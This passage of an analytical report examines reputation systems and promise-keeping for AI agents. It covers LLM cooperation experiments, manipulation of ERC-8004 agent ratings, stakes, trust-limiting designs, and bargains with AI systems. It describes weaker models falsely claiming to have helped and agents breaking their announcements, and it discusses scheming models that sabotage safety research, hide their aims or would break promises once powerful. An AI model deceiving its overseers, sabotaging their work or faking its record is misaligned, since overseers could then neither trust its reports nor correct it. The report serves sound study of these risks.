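The reasoning models behaved much as economic theory predicts. They never donated when nobody else would hear about it, and cooperated more when they had reason to value the future more. If everyone knew when the game would end, they mostly refused to cooperate even when agents could gossip, whereas some chat models kept helping. They were also more likely to criticise someone who had refused to help, while chat models tended to respond with neutral comments. In notes written before deciding, agents that cooperated mentioned reputation and later rewards, while those that didn't focused on what they would immediately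 give up and on the recipient's inability to return the favour.

The reasoning models changed their behaviour when their incentives changed, which is better evidence that they respond to reputation than a high rate of cooperation alone. A model that helps whether or not anyone is watching may simply have learned to be agreeable. Responding to incentives makes the reasoning models more predictable partners while future business is valuable, but it also means that reputation stops restraining them when they know the interactions are about to end.

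### Liars and colluders

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether gossip could withstand dishonest agents. They first added a greedy agent that always refused to help and never sent messages. The others cooperated with it less and less as reports of its behavior spread.

They then added two agents that refused to help anyone, praised each other and made false accusations against the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders on average. The more capable agents compared public messages with their own experience and discounted accusations that didn't fit. But two colluders are a mild attack compared with the thousands of identities one operator could create.

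Another experiment let donors report on their own conduct. The stronger reasoning models mostly cooperated and reported honestly, while some weaker models refused to help, claimed to have helped, and ended up earning less.

The wording of the messages also affected cooperation. When the researchers replaced gossip with a choice between "1" and "0", cooperation fell sharply unless they had told agents in advance that 1 was good and 0 was bad. Even with that explanation, several models cooperated less than they had with gossip. Agents can learn from a written message what someone did and whether the sender approves, which helps them agree on how to treat that person. This supports Tewolde's suggestion that his agents lacked a shared norm.

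### Why the results differ

Several features of the gossip experiments made cooperation easier. For example, all agents in a population used the same model, so they probably interpreted complaints in similar ways. The *CoopEval* agents, by contrast, faced five other contestants, some of which defected from the start. Agents in a real market would also come from different developers.

Future points were also worth more in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. They normally used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives one point per round a present value of 100, compared with 5 at the 0.8 used in *CoopEval*. This can't explain the whole difference, since an 80 per cent chance of another round was enough to make cooperation worthwhile in *CoopEval*, and raising it to 90 per cent didn't help.

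The gossip experiments were also short. Each agent made only four donation decisions per game, although it had been led to expect many more rounds. A population that cooperates fully over four decisions might still not recover from a later mistake or run of false reports.

Zhu and colleagues compared gossip mainly with agents knowing nothing about strangers, while Tewolde and colleagues gave agents accurate records but no discussion. No group of agents played the same games once with gossip and once with accurate records, so the studies don't establish how much of the difference in their results is due to gossip.

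Earlier research has similar limits. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied a donation game between language models. Tewolde and colleagues note that it tested each model only against copies of itself and gave agents limited information about the past. According to Zhu and colleagues, a central source supplied that information, and because the game had a known end, purely selfish players had no stable reason to cooperate. Any cooperation in such a game must come from something other than a simple calculation of future rewards, such as habits the models learned in training.

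Zhu and colleagues also object that some earlier studies included altruistic agents, which can start a cycle of cooperation that selfish agents would not start on their own. Anastassacos and colleagues likewise relied partly on programs with fixed behaviour. These studies can show how cooperation spreads once it has begun, but a marketplace operator can't count on any of its customers' agents being altruistic.

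In *CoopEval* and the donation game, agents also had to play with whomever they met, so they could punish a bad partner only by defecting or withholding help. A café owner can instead take her business to an honest rival, which protects her from the cheat and rewards the rival. Reputation might therefore work better among agents that can choose their partners, although a newcomer without a record might then never be chosen.

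### Delays, replacements and planned exits

These experiments involve quick decisions by agents that stay the same throughout. They don't include the cases where a good record is most likely to mislead, such as a promise that falls due months later, a new model operating under an old name, or an agent that behaves well so it can cheat at the end.

To test a delayed promise, researchers could have an agent accept a payment in round 2 and promise to return part of it in round 12. A record that covers only three rounds, as in *CoopEval*, would no longer contain the promise by then, so other agents could not tell whether the agent had kept it. The agent might also have forgotten the promise itself, so an experiment would need to distinguish forgetting a promise from deciding to break it.

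Researchers could easily replace an agent's model in the *CoopEval* setting. Suppose an agent has cooperated for ten rounds of the prisoners' dilemma, and researchers then replace its model with one that always defects, keeping the same name. The next partner sees three cooperative choices and may cooperate. If it does, the new model earns 3 points and the partner earns none. Researchers could count how many more partners lose points before others stop cooperating. They could then repeat the test, telling agents that the model has changed, to see whether they trust the old record less.

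The existing tests closest to a planned final breach are the greedy agent and the games with a known end. But the greedy agent refuses to help from the beginning, so others can see from its record that it is uncooperative. In the games with a known end, everyone knows when the temptation will come. The retiring roaster is more dangerous because only he knows which month will be his last. Researchers could reproduce his position by privately telling one agent when it will leave while the others expect the game to continue.

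The reasoning models refused to cooperate if everyone knew when the game would end, which suggests that they might also cheat if only they knew. To profit fully, they would have to cooperate until the last moment, which requires more planning than defecting throughout. A test of this should also make defecting more tempting over time, because people tend to entrust more to someone with a good record. In *CoopEval*, the gain from defecting on a cooperative partner is the same in every round. Tewolde says his group is now studying how cooperation mechanisms perform against deceptive and exploitative agents.

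## What do the first reputation systems for AI agents show?

Outside the laboratory, AI agents have been collecting public ratings since January 2026. That month ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating agents, went live on Ethereum, a blockchain that can run small programs. People from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google wrote the standard, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*. They wanted agents from different companies to find and hire each other without a central marketplace, so anyone can register an agent and almost anyone can rate it.

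### From registration to a first rating

ERC-8004 has separate registries for identity, reputation and validation. Suppose an operator wants to offer an agent that buys supplies for cafés.

1. He registers it in the identity registry, which creates a token with a new number, say 22. Whoever holds the token owns the agent's entry.
2. He links the token to a registration file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses where others can reach it. He can change this file later.
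3. A café's own agent finds entry 22, hires the agent and pays it. The standard doesn't handle payments, so they use a separate system such as x402, which lets software pay for services over the web.
4. The café's agent sends feedback to the reputation registry. This is a number with optional labels, such as "quality", and an optional link to further details. The registry rejects feedback from the agent's owner or authorised operator, but accepts it from any other account.
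5. The next customer asks the registry for an average, and chooses which reviewers and labels to include.

The validation registry is for independent checks. The operator could ask a validator to repeat a job or verify a cryptographic proof that the agent did it properly, and the validator would answer with a number from 0 to 100.

An early draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required feedback scores to be between 0 and 100, and customers needed the agent's signed permission to leave one. The version in use has neither rule. The draft warned that requiring permission would only partly prevent abuse, since a dishonest operator could give it to invented customers.

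The owner can also sell the token, and the ratings go with it. In the online discussion of *ERC-8004*, one developer objected that a rated agent might not produce the same results for its buyer. The same problem can arise without a sale, because an operator can replace the model behind entry 22 and keep its ratings.

### What three blockchains recorded

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the registries on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains. The study was first released in June. The figures below come from the 20 October 2026 revision and cover the period from launch to 13 May.

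By then the three blockchains held 173,473 registrations, but most were placeholders. Only 3 per cent of entries on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. The researchers found no validation registry operating on any of them, so the independent checks were still only planned.

About a fifth of the registered agents had ratings, but an average of these ratings has no clear meaning because they did not all measure the same thing. Some reviewers scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100, sometimes under the same label. On Base, 730 of the "ratings" were revenue figures, often in the thousands.

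There was also little evidence that reviewers had dealt with the agents they rated. On each blockchain, at least 98.7 per cent of feedback came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Reviewers might have paid without attaching proof, so the researchers checked payment records on Base. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers there had sent the kind of payment that x402 uses for USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar.

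Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by checking who had funded their accounts. A new account can't do anything until someone sends it a little of the blockchain's own currency. The researchers traced the first payment each reviewer's account received back to its source, and flagged reviewers who shared a source. They then removed the flagged reviewers' feedback and counted how many agents still had any.

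| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left without feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

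A shared source of money doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts. A company that pays the first fees of many customers would link their accounts too, so the method may flag some honest reviewers. It would also miss an operator who funds each false account separately. But the behaviour of the largest groups looks automated, because their accounts went through long lists of agents and gave the same scores with the same labels. On Base, one reviewer rated a single agent 1,181 times.

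Among agents that also had other feedback, flagged reviews raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. These shifts are hard to interpret when the scores use different scales. They could come from attacks on competitors, or from programs that give every agent a middling score.

Scores are easy to manipulate because the registry calculates a plain average and accepts almost any number as a rating. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single rating of (n + 1)T − nm moves the average to any target T. For example, an agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs one rating of 190 to reach 90. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to 0.

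Capping ratings at 100 would stop this trick, but manipulation would still be possible. The agent with ten ratings would need ten additional perfect ratings to reach 90, but most agents have so few ratings that the median agent would still need only one more. The cost in the table is the network fee for that one rating.

Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of a fake rating on Base with the payments that agents there have received. The median is $0.70, 259 times the cost of the fake rating. A fake rating would not necessarily earn anyone $0.70, and the researchers did not investigate whether manipulated scores had caused losses. With sums this small, few people have had much reason to attack or defend the system, but that may change as the market grows. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of registered identities at more than 550,000 by October 2026, though this is a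 poor guide to how many agents are working.

The standard's designers expected customers to rely on other services to decide which reviewers were credible, not to trust the raw average. One such service, Helixa, already calculates its own scores for agents on Base. But a better filter can't supply missing evidence, and if the flags are right, an accurate filter on Base would leave nearly nine in ten rated agents with no reputation.

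The registries therefore haven't yet tested whether reputation restrains AI agents. A bad rating can deter an operator only if customers would believe it, and they now have little reason to believe any rating.

### How a better reputation can make cheating pay

Accurate ratings would not remove the temptation to cheat. In Gatta and colleagues' model, the amount of business that customers entrust to an agent, v, depends on both its score and the length of its record. In their numerical examples, score and record length each run from 0 to 1, and v is proportional to the square root of their product. If an agent with the best possible score and the longest record attracts $100 of business per period, an agent with a score of 0.81 and a record length of 0.25 attracts $45. If the second agent's record length grows to 0.81 and its score stays the same, it attracts $81.

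If the agent cheats, it gains

(t − s)v − r.

Here t is the share of the business it can take, s is the stake it forfeits per dollar of business, and r is the cost of starting again. If it stays honest, it earns

fv − asv,

minus whatever it spends on doing the work well. The fee is f, and a is the cost of keeping a dollar locked up as a stake when it could be earning money elsewhere.

Suppose the agent can take half of what customers entrust to it, earns a 5 per cent fee, and pays $10 to start again. The table leaves out future income and the cost of doing the work well. For the last column, suppose also that each dollar of stake costs 2 cents per period.

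| Business entrusted (v) | Gain from cheating without a stake | Honest profit without a stake | Stake needed per dollar of business |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0 | $1 | None |
| $50 | $15 | $2.50 | $0.26 |
| $100 | $40 | $5 | $0.36 |
| $1,000 | $490 | $50 | $0.45 |

The stake needed is the one at which cheating and honesty pay equally:

s = (t − f − r/v)/(1 − a).

With $100 of business, the required share is (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.1)/0.98, or about 0.36, so the agent has to deposit about $36. An agent with little business doesn't have to deposit anything, because what it could take wouldn't cover the cost of starting over. As its reputation improves, that fixed cost matters less and the required share rises.

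These figures overstate the problem, because an honest agent also keeps its future business. Gatta and colleagues obtain an exact result for records that change very slowly. An agent with $100 of business and no stake can expect honest income worth $5/(1 − d), where d is the discount factor. That is $25 when d is 0.8, $50 when it is 0.9 and $100 when it is 0.95. If a new identity would attract almost no business, cheating is worth about $40, so the agent cheats when d is 0.8 and stays honest at the two higher values. Even at 0.8, a stake of about 17 cents per dollar, less than half the short-run figure, is enough to keep it honest.

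In the same calculation, each extra dollar of business that a better reputation brings adds t to what the agent can take now and f/(1 − d) to the value of its honest income. With t at 0.5 and f at 0.05, the two are equal when d is 0.9. A better reputation gives an agent more reason to behave if it is more patient than that, and makes cheating more attractive if it is less patient. The effect of faster-changing records can also differ from one agent to another.

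All this assumes that a cheat loses its business for a long time. Suppose d is 0.95, but a new identity immediately attracts $50 of business. The agent can then cheat every period, taking $25 and paying $10 for another identity. Those future thefts are worth $285 today, far more than a lifetime of honest income. Repeated cheating beats honesty once a new identity immediately brings in more than about $26 of business. A stake of 36 cents per dollar of business would stop this, because the agent would then lose almost $3 on each $25 theft.

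A cheat can profit even more by keeping its old name than by taking a new one. Gatta and colleagues compare an agent that has to start again from almost nothing with one that keeps part of its record, and find that cheating is generally profitable in more situations for the second. If the reputation score is a plain average of ratings, nearly all of a long record survives, because one bad rating barely changes the average.

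### What stakes cost honest agents

An honest agent gets its stake back, but can't use the money in the meantime. With $100 of business, tying up a $36 stake costs the agent about 71 cents per period, or 14 per cent of its $5 fee. If the money could have earned 5 per cent elsewhere, the required stake would be slightly higher and the lost earnings would equal 37 per cent of the fee.

Gatta and colleagues also find that a larger stake never makes an honest agent work harder, and may make it work less carefully. Good work attracts future business, but each dollar of that business is less profitable when the agent has to deposit more for it. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating, preferably in a form that earns interest while locked up.

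If capital is expensive enough, a larger stake can make cheating more tempting for agents with a lot of business, because it reduces their honest income by more than it reduces the gain from a breach. In the researchers' slow-record case, this never leads an honest agent to cheat. They leave open what happens when the stake costs an agent more than its whole fee.

The formula also assumes that the agent loses its stake after every breach. But someone has to prove the breach, and ERC-8004 leaves that to validators. If they proved only half of all breaches, and the agent abandoned its name after every breach, proved or not, the stake on $100 of business would have to be about $73, which is more than the $50 the agent could steal.

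### Ratings from paying customers

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the reputation registry accept feedback only with evidence of a real transaction, such as a completed payment. This would exclude the great majority of existing records and make fake ratings more expensive.

How much payment adds to the cost of fake ratings depends on where the money goes. An operator can pay his own agent $10 from a second account, leave a perfect rating, and reuse the $10. A thousand paid ratings would cost him only network fees. If a marketplace kept a 5 per cent commission on each payment, they would cost him another $500. That cost might deter someone who hopes to steal $50, but not someone who expects customers to entrust his agent with thousands of dollars.

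The researchers therefore also suggest that the registry give more weight to larger payments, limit the influence of reviewers who share a source of money, and replace the average with the median. The median is less sensitive to a single extreme rating, but an attacker can still control it by supplying about half of all ratings. That would take only a few ratings, because rated agents have between two and seven on average, depending on the blockchain.

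A record can mislead even when the customers are genuine. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The payments would be real and the ratings honest, as with the roaster who had delivered many small sacks before he asked for a large loan. Customers could allow for this if each rating showed the kind of job and the amount of money involved.

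### Limiting what an agent can take

Zhang and colleagues try to limit the damage when ratings are wrong. In AgentValve, each agent states, as an amount of money, how much it trusts particular other agents. A payment goes through only if a chain of trust leads from the buyer to the seller and every link has enough unused capacity. Large payments can use several chains at once.

Suppose two honest cafés each trust a dishonest supplier with $10. He creates four more identities, which trust each other with $1,000 apiece. Any payment from the cafés to his identities has to cross one of the two $10 links, so together the cafés can lose at most $20 at any one time. This system resembles the personal scores that Cheng and Friedman found could resist false identities, but it limits payments directly.

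When a payment goes through, AgentValve reserves the trust it used until the buyer reports back:

- After positive feedback, the software frees the reserved amount and also raises the buyer's direct trust in the seller by the size of the payment.
- After neutral feedback, or if no report arrives before a deadline, it only frees the reserved amount.
- After negative feedback, it removes the reserved amount for good.

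A malicious buyer could use false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. AgentValve limits this damage by requiring such a buyer to have paid honest sellers first and by restricting the length of the chains. With a limit of six links per chain, the buyer can destroy at most $5 of trust between honest agents for each dollar it has paid them.

The researchers tested AgentValve with up to 10,000 fake identities. The amount at risk stayed the same as identities were added, whereas under simple rules that added up positive ratings or sales, it grew in proportion to their number. AgentValve's design already implies this result, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

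AgentValve's protections can also cause it to refuse many payments. In a 1,055-participant network built from Ethereum transactions, it accepted half of 100 sample payments under generous settings and only 13 under strict ones. For 44 of the 100, no set of chains had enough trust. It accepted nearly all payments in denser simulated networks, but real markets may not become that dense. A payment over a direct link also costs about 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, which is a lot when the typical agent on Base has received only $0.70 in total.

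Newcomers depend on a group of participants the system assumes are honest. Each new seller pays a non-refundable fee and receives an equal amount of trust from a member of this group. Anyone creating a thousand fake sellers would therefore have to pay a thousand fees. But somebody must choose the trusted group and keep dishonest members out.

Good conduct raises the limit, so a patient cheat can still build up trust and then exploit it. After ten satisfactory orders of $25 each, a café's direct trust in its supplier has grown by $250, and the supplier can disappear with a payment of that size. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentValve limits how much honest agents can lose at one time, but not their total losses over time.

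They also recognise that if a customer discovers a fraud too late to report it, the software frees the reserved trust and the seller can commit the same fraud again. A loan due in a year would need a deadline at least a year away, and the trust behind the loan would be unavailable for anything else until then.

### Letting old ratings fade

An agent may change within hours, so some designers give old ratings less weight. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a shared service where agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. An add-on can automate these ratings by having a small AI model judge each interaction.

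Cairn halves the weight of every rating after three days. It also pulls scores towards 0.5, its value for "unknown", when there is little recent evidence. If n is the remaining weight of all ratings and g is the part that came from good ones, the score is

c × (g + 1)/(n + 2) + (1 − c) × 0.5, where c = n/(n + 3).

An agent with ten new, perfect ratings scores 0.82. If nobody rates it again, its score falls to 0.72 after three days and 0.52 after twelve. One terrible rating lowers an unknown agent's score only from 0.5 to 0.46.

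This design responds quickly to a change of model. Suppose an agent does 20 jobs a day for 50 days without a failure, and then fails every job. A plain average of its results would take 50 days to fall to 0.5. Cairn gives half of the weight to the last three days, so the agent's score falls to about 0.5 in three days.

Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's scoring in simulations that included agents which answered correctly at first and then always wrongly. Cairn detected 95 per cent of these agents within the simulated period, and the rest when the simulation ran longer. The agents were programs with fixed behaviour, so they didn't adapt to the rules as a clever operator might.

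Detection also didn't last. Once an agent had a bad score, other agents mostly avoided it, so it received few new ratings and the old ones counted for less over time. Others then tried it again, had more failures, and lowered its score again. Mailath and Samuelson's survey describes the same weakness in markets where customers see only recent actions.

Another problem arose when agents refused to deal with anyone below a fixed score and level of confidence. The system then identified hardly any persistent liars, because nobody dealt with them or reported on them. It identified them almost perfectly when agents chose partners at random or merely preferred those with better scores. An honest newcomer would also be refused under the fixed cutoff, because it has no ratings and therefore a confidence of zero.

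Cairn also depends on most raters being honest. Slanderers who gave everyone the lowest score did little harm when they were few, but as they approached half of all agents, nearly every honest agent came to look bad. On BNB Smart Chain and Base, flagged reviewers wrote more than 90% of the feedback. Cairn's formula would not correct those records, because the false ratings are as recent as the honest ones.

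Warnings can also be hard to find by searching. Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's search function on 933 ratings of real tools and data sources. Given a description of a task, the search listed the tool or source an agent had used among its first five results 72 per cent of the time, but only 34 per cent of the time when most ratings of that tool or source were bad. Customers who search by task may therefore never see the complaints.

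A three-day half-life for ratings suits a tool that either works or doesn't, but it is far too short for a promise that falls due in two months. By then, a rating from the day of the promise has about a millionth of its original weight. After three weeks, ten bad ratings together count for less than a tenth of one new rating, so an operator whose agent has cheated can escape them without taking a new name if he is able to wait.

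*Deliberative Curation* (2026) instead proposes that an inactive agent keep its score while the uncertainty around that score grows. A cheat could no longer return to a neutral score by waiting. But an agent with an excellent record would also keep its high score while inactive, even if its operator had replaced the model. Customers would therefore have to examine the uncertainty as closely as the score.

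## Can people and AI systems hold each other to promises?

Ratings and deposits restrain an AI agent mainly through its operator, who loses money if the agent misbehaves. Some researchers have also considered bargains with the AI system itself. For example, a developer might offer a model something it wants in return for honest help in finding out whether it is dangerous. Each side would have to trust the other, because the model might one day be strong enough to ignore the bargain, and the developer can erase the model's memory of it.

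### Would an AI system keep its word?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think people should not make such bargains with a system that may become superintelligent, or far more capable than people at almost everything. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they imagine a young AI system that doesn't care about human preferences but is still weak enough for people to shut down. It promises that if people let it grow, it will spend a large share of the universe's resources on a future they would love. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to break this promise once it no longer needs anyone's permission. Some of their reasons apply only to a superintelligence, but others apply to models sold today.

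People often keep promises even when cheating would pay, which Yudkowsky and Soares regard as an accident of evolution. A good reputation helps people who will deal with each other again, but natural selection could not easily produce genes for keeping promises only when reputation is at stake. It produced a general distaste for lying and cheating instead. Training shapes an AI model differently, so Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would produce the same distaste. They add that human honour often fails when one side becomes much stronger. European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist, though some colonial powers mostly kept their agreements.

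This argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, so experiments on present models can provide some evidence about it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker systems may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. They predict that this disposition would fail in a superintelligence, and no test of a present model can settle whether they are right.

Their second reason is that a superintelligence would lose nothing by breaking its word. If people could neither punish an AI system nor offer it anything it couldn't get for itself, its future dealings with them would be worth nothing to it. It would then have reason to cheat for even a tiny gain, however patient it was. This argument depends entirely on the imbalance of power. Developers can still retrain, withdraw or delete present models, although it is unclear whether a model would count any of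 these as a loss.

The third reason is that people can't verify what a system intends. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which a reckless rival is two months away from creating a second AI system that would wipe out humanity and destroy the first system. The first system has every reason to make an honest deal, and they suppose for the sake of argument that it could bind itself to one. People still couldn't tell a binding commitment from a lie or a sincere mistake. If the system offered them tools for reading its intentions, they wouldn't know whether the tools worked.

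Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to paying $8,000 for a used car that is worth $10,000 if it runs and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer needs at least an 80 per cent chance that the car runs. But a shrewd dealer may sell good cars to mechanics and broken ones to people who can't tell the difference, so his good record with mechanics wouldn't help an ordinary buyer.

Nobody can reliably tell what a current AI model intends, but people can often check its work and run it many times in the same situation. They could not test in advance how a superintelligence would act once it no longer needed them.

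Finally, the system that makes a promise may not be the one that has to keep it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest thinking of a weaker AI system and the smarter one it becomes as different people, and remark that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. A similar problem already arises when companies replace their models, since a new model has no obvious reason to honour what an old one agreed to. Leskelä suggests that AI systems may eventually become better at making commitments to each other, if later ones redesign themselves to be easier to inspect. People might still be unable to follow the inspection.

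### What models do when breaking a promise pays

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine AI models in six one-round games. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then let it choose its action in private. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases.

That figure overstates how often the models betrayed anyone. They broke their announcements 72.9 per cent of the time when they could gain without harming the group, but 38.4 per cent of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense. The researchers had also chosen the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they hadn't made themselves.

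Another AI model read the models' written reasoning and rated how aware they seemed that they were breaking a promise. For most models, most breaches came with little or no sign of awareness. If the written reasoning reflects how the models actually decided, threatening their reputation might have little effect, because a penalty for breaking promises deters only a party that notices it is about to break one.

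In a companion study, *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi and colleagues let models choose their own announcements. Five agents played ten rounds. In each round they wrote a private plan, announced an action, and then decided what to do. Afterwards they saw everyone's announcements and actions, and rated how much they trusted each other. The table shows how much the rate of broken announcements varied between games when all five agents ran on the same model.

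| Model | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many broken announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, when the lowest effort set everyone's reward | 61.9%, when one player had to pay or all would lose |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, when the lowest effort set everyone's reward | 96.7%, when players split a restaurant bill |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2%, when overfishing could ruin a shared lake | 98.6%, when players wanted to visit a bar only if it was fairly empty |

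In the games with the most broken announcements, the agents had already described more than 90 per cent of the breaches in their private plans. These plans, like the written explanations in *CoopEval*, may not show what caused the agents' choices.

Breaking an announcement didn't always hurt anyone. In the restaurant game, five diners split the bill equally. Each earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but each diner earns more by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others do. Five Llama agents broke 98.4 per cent of their announcements and still earned almost 3 each, because they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. Five GPT agents did the opposite, breaking nearly as many announcements and earning 2 each.

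A visible record could also make agents more honest without making them more cooperative. When Claude and GPT agents played the restaurant game together, both at first usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they announced the expensive dish and ordered it, and their trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale. They still earned only 2 each, because they had become honest by no longer promising to cooperate. Some firms in Fudenberg and colleagues' model similarly keep a perfect record by promising only low quality.

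Llama did much worse in mixed groups. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, compared with 2.62 for each Claude agent. It seems to have believed their announcements and ordered the cheap dish, and the gap lasted all ten rounds even though it could see what they ordered. The record of the Claude agents' orders could not protect a partner that failed to act on it, and the Llama agent had no option to leave the table.

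These experiments provide little evidence about promises to people. In the ten-round study, the researchers instructed agents to maximise their own outcome, and they warn against using their figures to estimate deception in deployed systems. The agents also made their promises to other AI agents, and only points were at stake.

### Bargains with systems that can't take over

Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025) argue that limited bargains may work with AI systems that are not yet very powerful. Their blog post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *Making deals with early schemers*, considers a model that hides its real aims and quietly sabotages safety research, but has no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future.

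The model's developer would donate money to a foundation that represents the model's interests. In return, the model would stop its sabotage, reveal security weaknesses it had found, and demonstrate how it could deceive its overseers. The developer could check some of this at once and release part of the money. The rest would stay invested until people had better tools for checking, from stored records, whether the model had kept its side of the deal.

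The model might accept because its alternatives are poor. It is unlikely to take over by itself, and a newer model with different aims will probably replace it soon. Suppose that control of the future is worth 100 to the model and it has a 1 per cent chance of getting it, so that chance is worth 1. If the model were certain that people would keep their promise, it would accept any offer worth more than 1. If it thought there was only a 25 per cent chance that they would, the offer would have to be worth more than 4.

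A model with a 50 per cent chance of taking control would need a much larger offer. The offer would have to be at least 50 if the model trusted people completely, and 200 if it thought they had a 25 per cent chance of keeping their promise, which is twice as much as there is to give. Stastny and colleagues accept that a powerful system with unlimited ambitions would probably ignore their offer. On this they agree with Yudkowsky and Soares, who concede that weaker systems may keep deals.

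The bargain also doesn't depend on a superintelligence later keeping a promise. The model helps first and people pay later, so the early help can be useful whatever the model's successors do. The delayed payment works like the retiring roaster's bond, and it gives the model a reason to want people to stay in control, since they could not pay otherwise. But delayed payment offers little to a model that cares only about the near future.

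A model that agrees to a deal in one conversation won't automatically remember it in others. Stastny and colleagues suggest training the model on documents about the agreement, but acknowledge that it might accept a deal without being able to follow it elsewhere. A model with nothing to confess might also accept, so they would probably pay only if there were evidence that the model had been scheming and could help.

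### Why should an AI system believe people?

Stastny and colleagues consider people's own credibility the main obstacle. A café owner who doubts a roaster can ask other cafés about him, but a model depends on its developer for almost all its information. The developer selects the model's training data and can control its inputs and memory. After a negotiation, the developer keeps whatever the model revealed, while the model by default has no memory of the conversation.

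Researchers also routinely test models in invented situations, so a model has reason to suspect that an offer is another test. Suppose that 99 out of every 100 offers are tests in which nobody pays. A model that knows this but can't tell which offer is real would need a promise of more than 100 times what it gives up. If researchers stopped running 95 of the 99 tests, one offer in five would be real, and a promise of more than five times what the model gives up would be enough.

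In *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden proposes three policies that could make such offers more believable:

- Developers would not deceive models about the kinds of deals they may later want to make honestly. They could still test models with staged opportunities to misbehave, or train them on false information about weapons.
- Developers would choose a string of characters that marks a message as honest, and stop outsiders from using it.
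- Developers would compensate a model if it harmed its own interests by helping people, particularly if someone had deceived it. They would have to keep the model's weights, and ideally its conversations, to work out later what they owed.

Finnveden knows of no way for a language model to check a cryptographic key without outside tools, which a developer could tamper with. He also says compensation would need an upper limit, because no company could hand over 80 per cent of all future resources to a model that had given up an 80 per cent chance of taking over.

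The evidence on whether people keep promises to AI models is mixed. According to Finnveden, one experiment in the "sleeper agents" study closely resembled an offer of a deal, but the researchers didn't follow through when the model confessed. In a later experiment, Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal if it revealed that it disagreed with its training, and he kept the main commitments. Claude's instructions contained false statements about how Anthropic trained it, but a staff member explained the true situation when Claude asked for more information.

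A deceived model is usually in the worst position to notice the deception, so others have to watch on its behalf. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) sets out rules for such oversight at an imaginary AI company. Only designated staff could use the marks that guarantee honesty. The company would log every use, and a compliance officer would review the log and report publicly each quarter. The company would also encourage whistleblowers and promise not to retaliate against them.

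Under Forethought's rules, the company would also have to leave evidence of its violations in the data it uses to train later models. Those models could then refuse to deal with a company that had cheated an earlier one. This resembles a market in which the roaster serves a different café each month and every café knows his history. Anthropic may have a similar audience in mind when it says it wants future models to look back on the constitution it wrote for Claude as honest and sincere.

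How well reputation restrains a company depends on how likely later models are to learn that it broke a promise. Suppose a company could save $10 million by refusing to pay a model what it promised, and that deals with each later generation of models are worth $4 million to it. With a discount factor of 0.8 per generation, losing those deals would cost the company 4 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8), or $16 million, so it should pay. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that later models will learn of the breach, the expected loss falls to $8 million and the company gains by breaking its promise. The company would also choose the later models' training data, which could let it hide the breach, although Finnveden hopes that a large amount of public discussion would be too hard to fake.

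A company that breaks a promise to an AI model harms only that model unless someone finds out. If someone does, the company is embarrassed and may find it harder to get the next model's help. A reader who commented on *Being honest with AIs* argued that this risk may be enough to make companies keep small promises, but that very high stakes call for a contract with real consequences.

### Contracts for AI systems

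Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the three scholars who proposed the "algorithmic corporation", want AI systems to be able to make enforceable contracts. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they present legal rights as a way to give AI systems less reason to turn to violence. If a company broke a contract with an AI system, a court could order it to pay damages, so the company could lose money as well as its reputation.

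A judge would be a more independent observer than the company's compliance officer. But the company would hold most of the evidence, and it could keep the model from learning that it had a claim. Someone outside the company would therefore need access to its records and the authority to sue.

The foundation that Stastny and colleagues propose could fill this role without new rights for AI systems. AI systems are not legal persons, but trustees could sign a contract with the developer for a model's benefit. The law isn't designed for this, so the contract might be hard to enforce. The model would also have to trust the trustees, and someone would need to be able to sue them if they betrayed the model.

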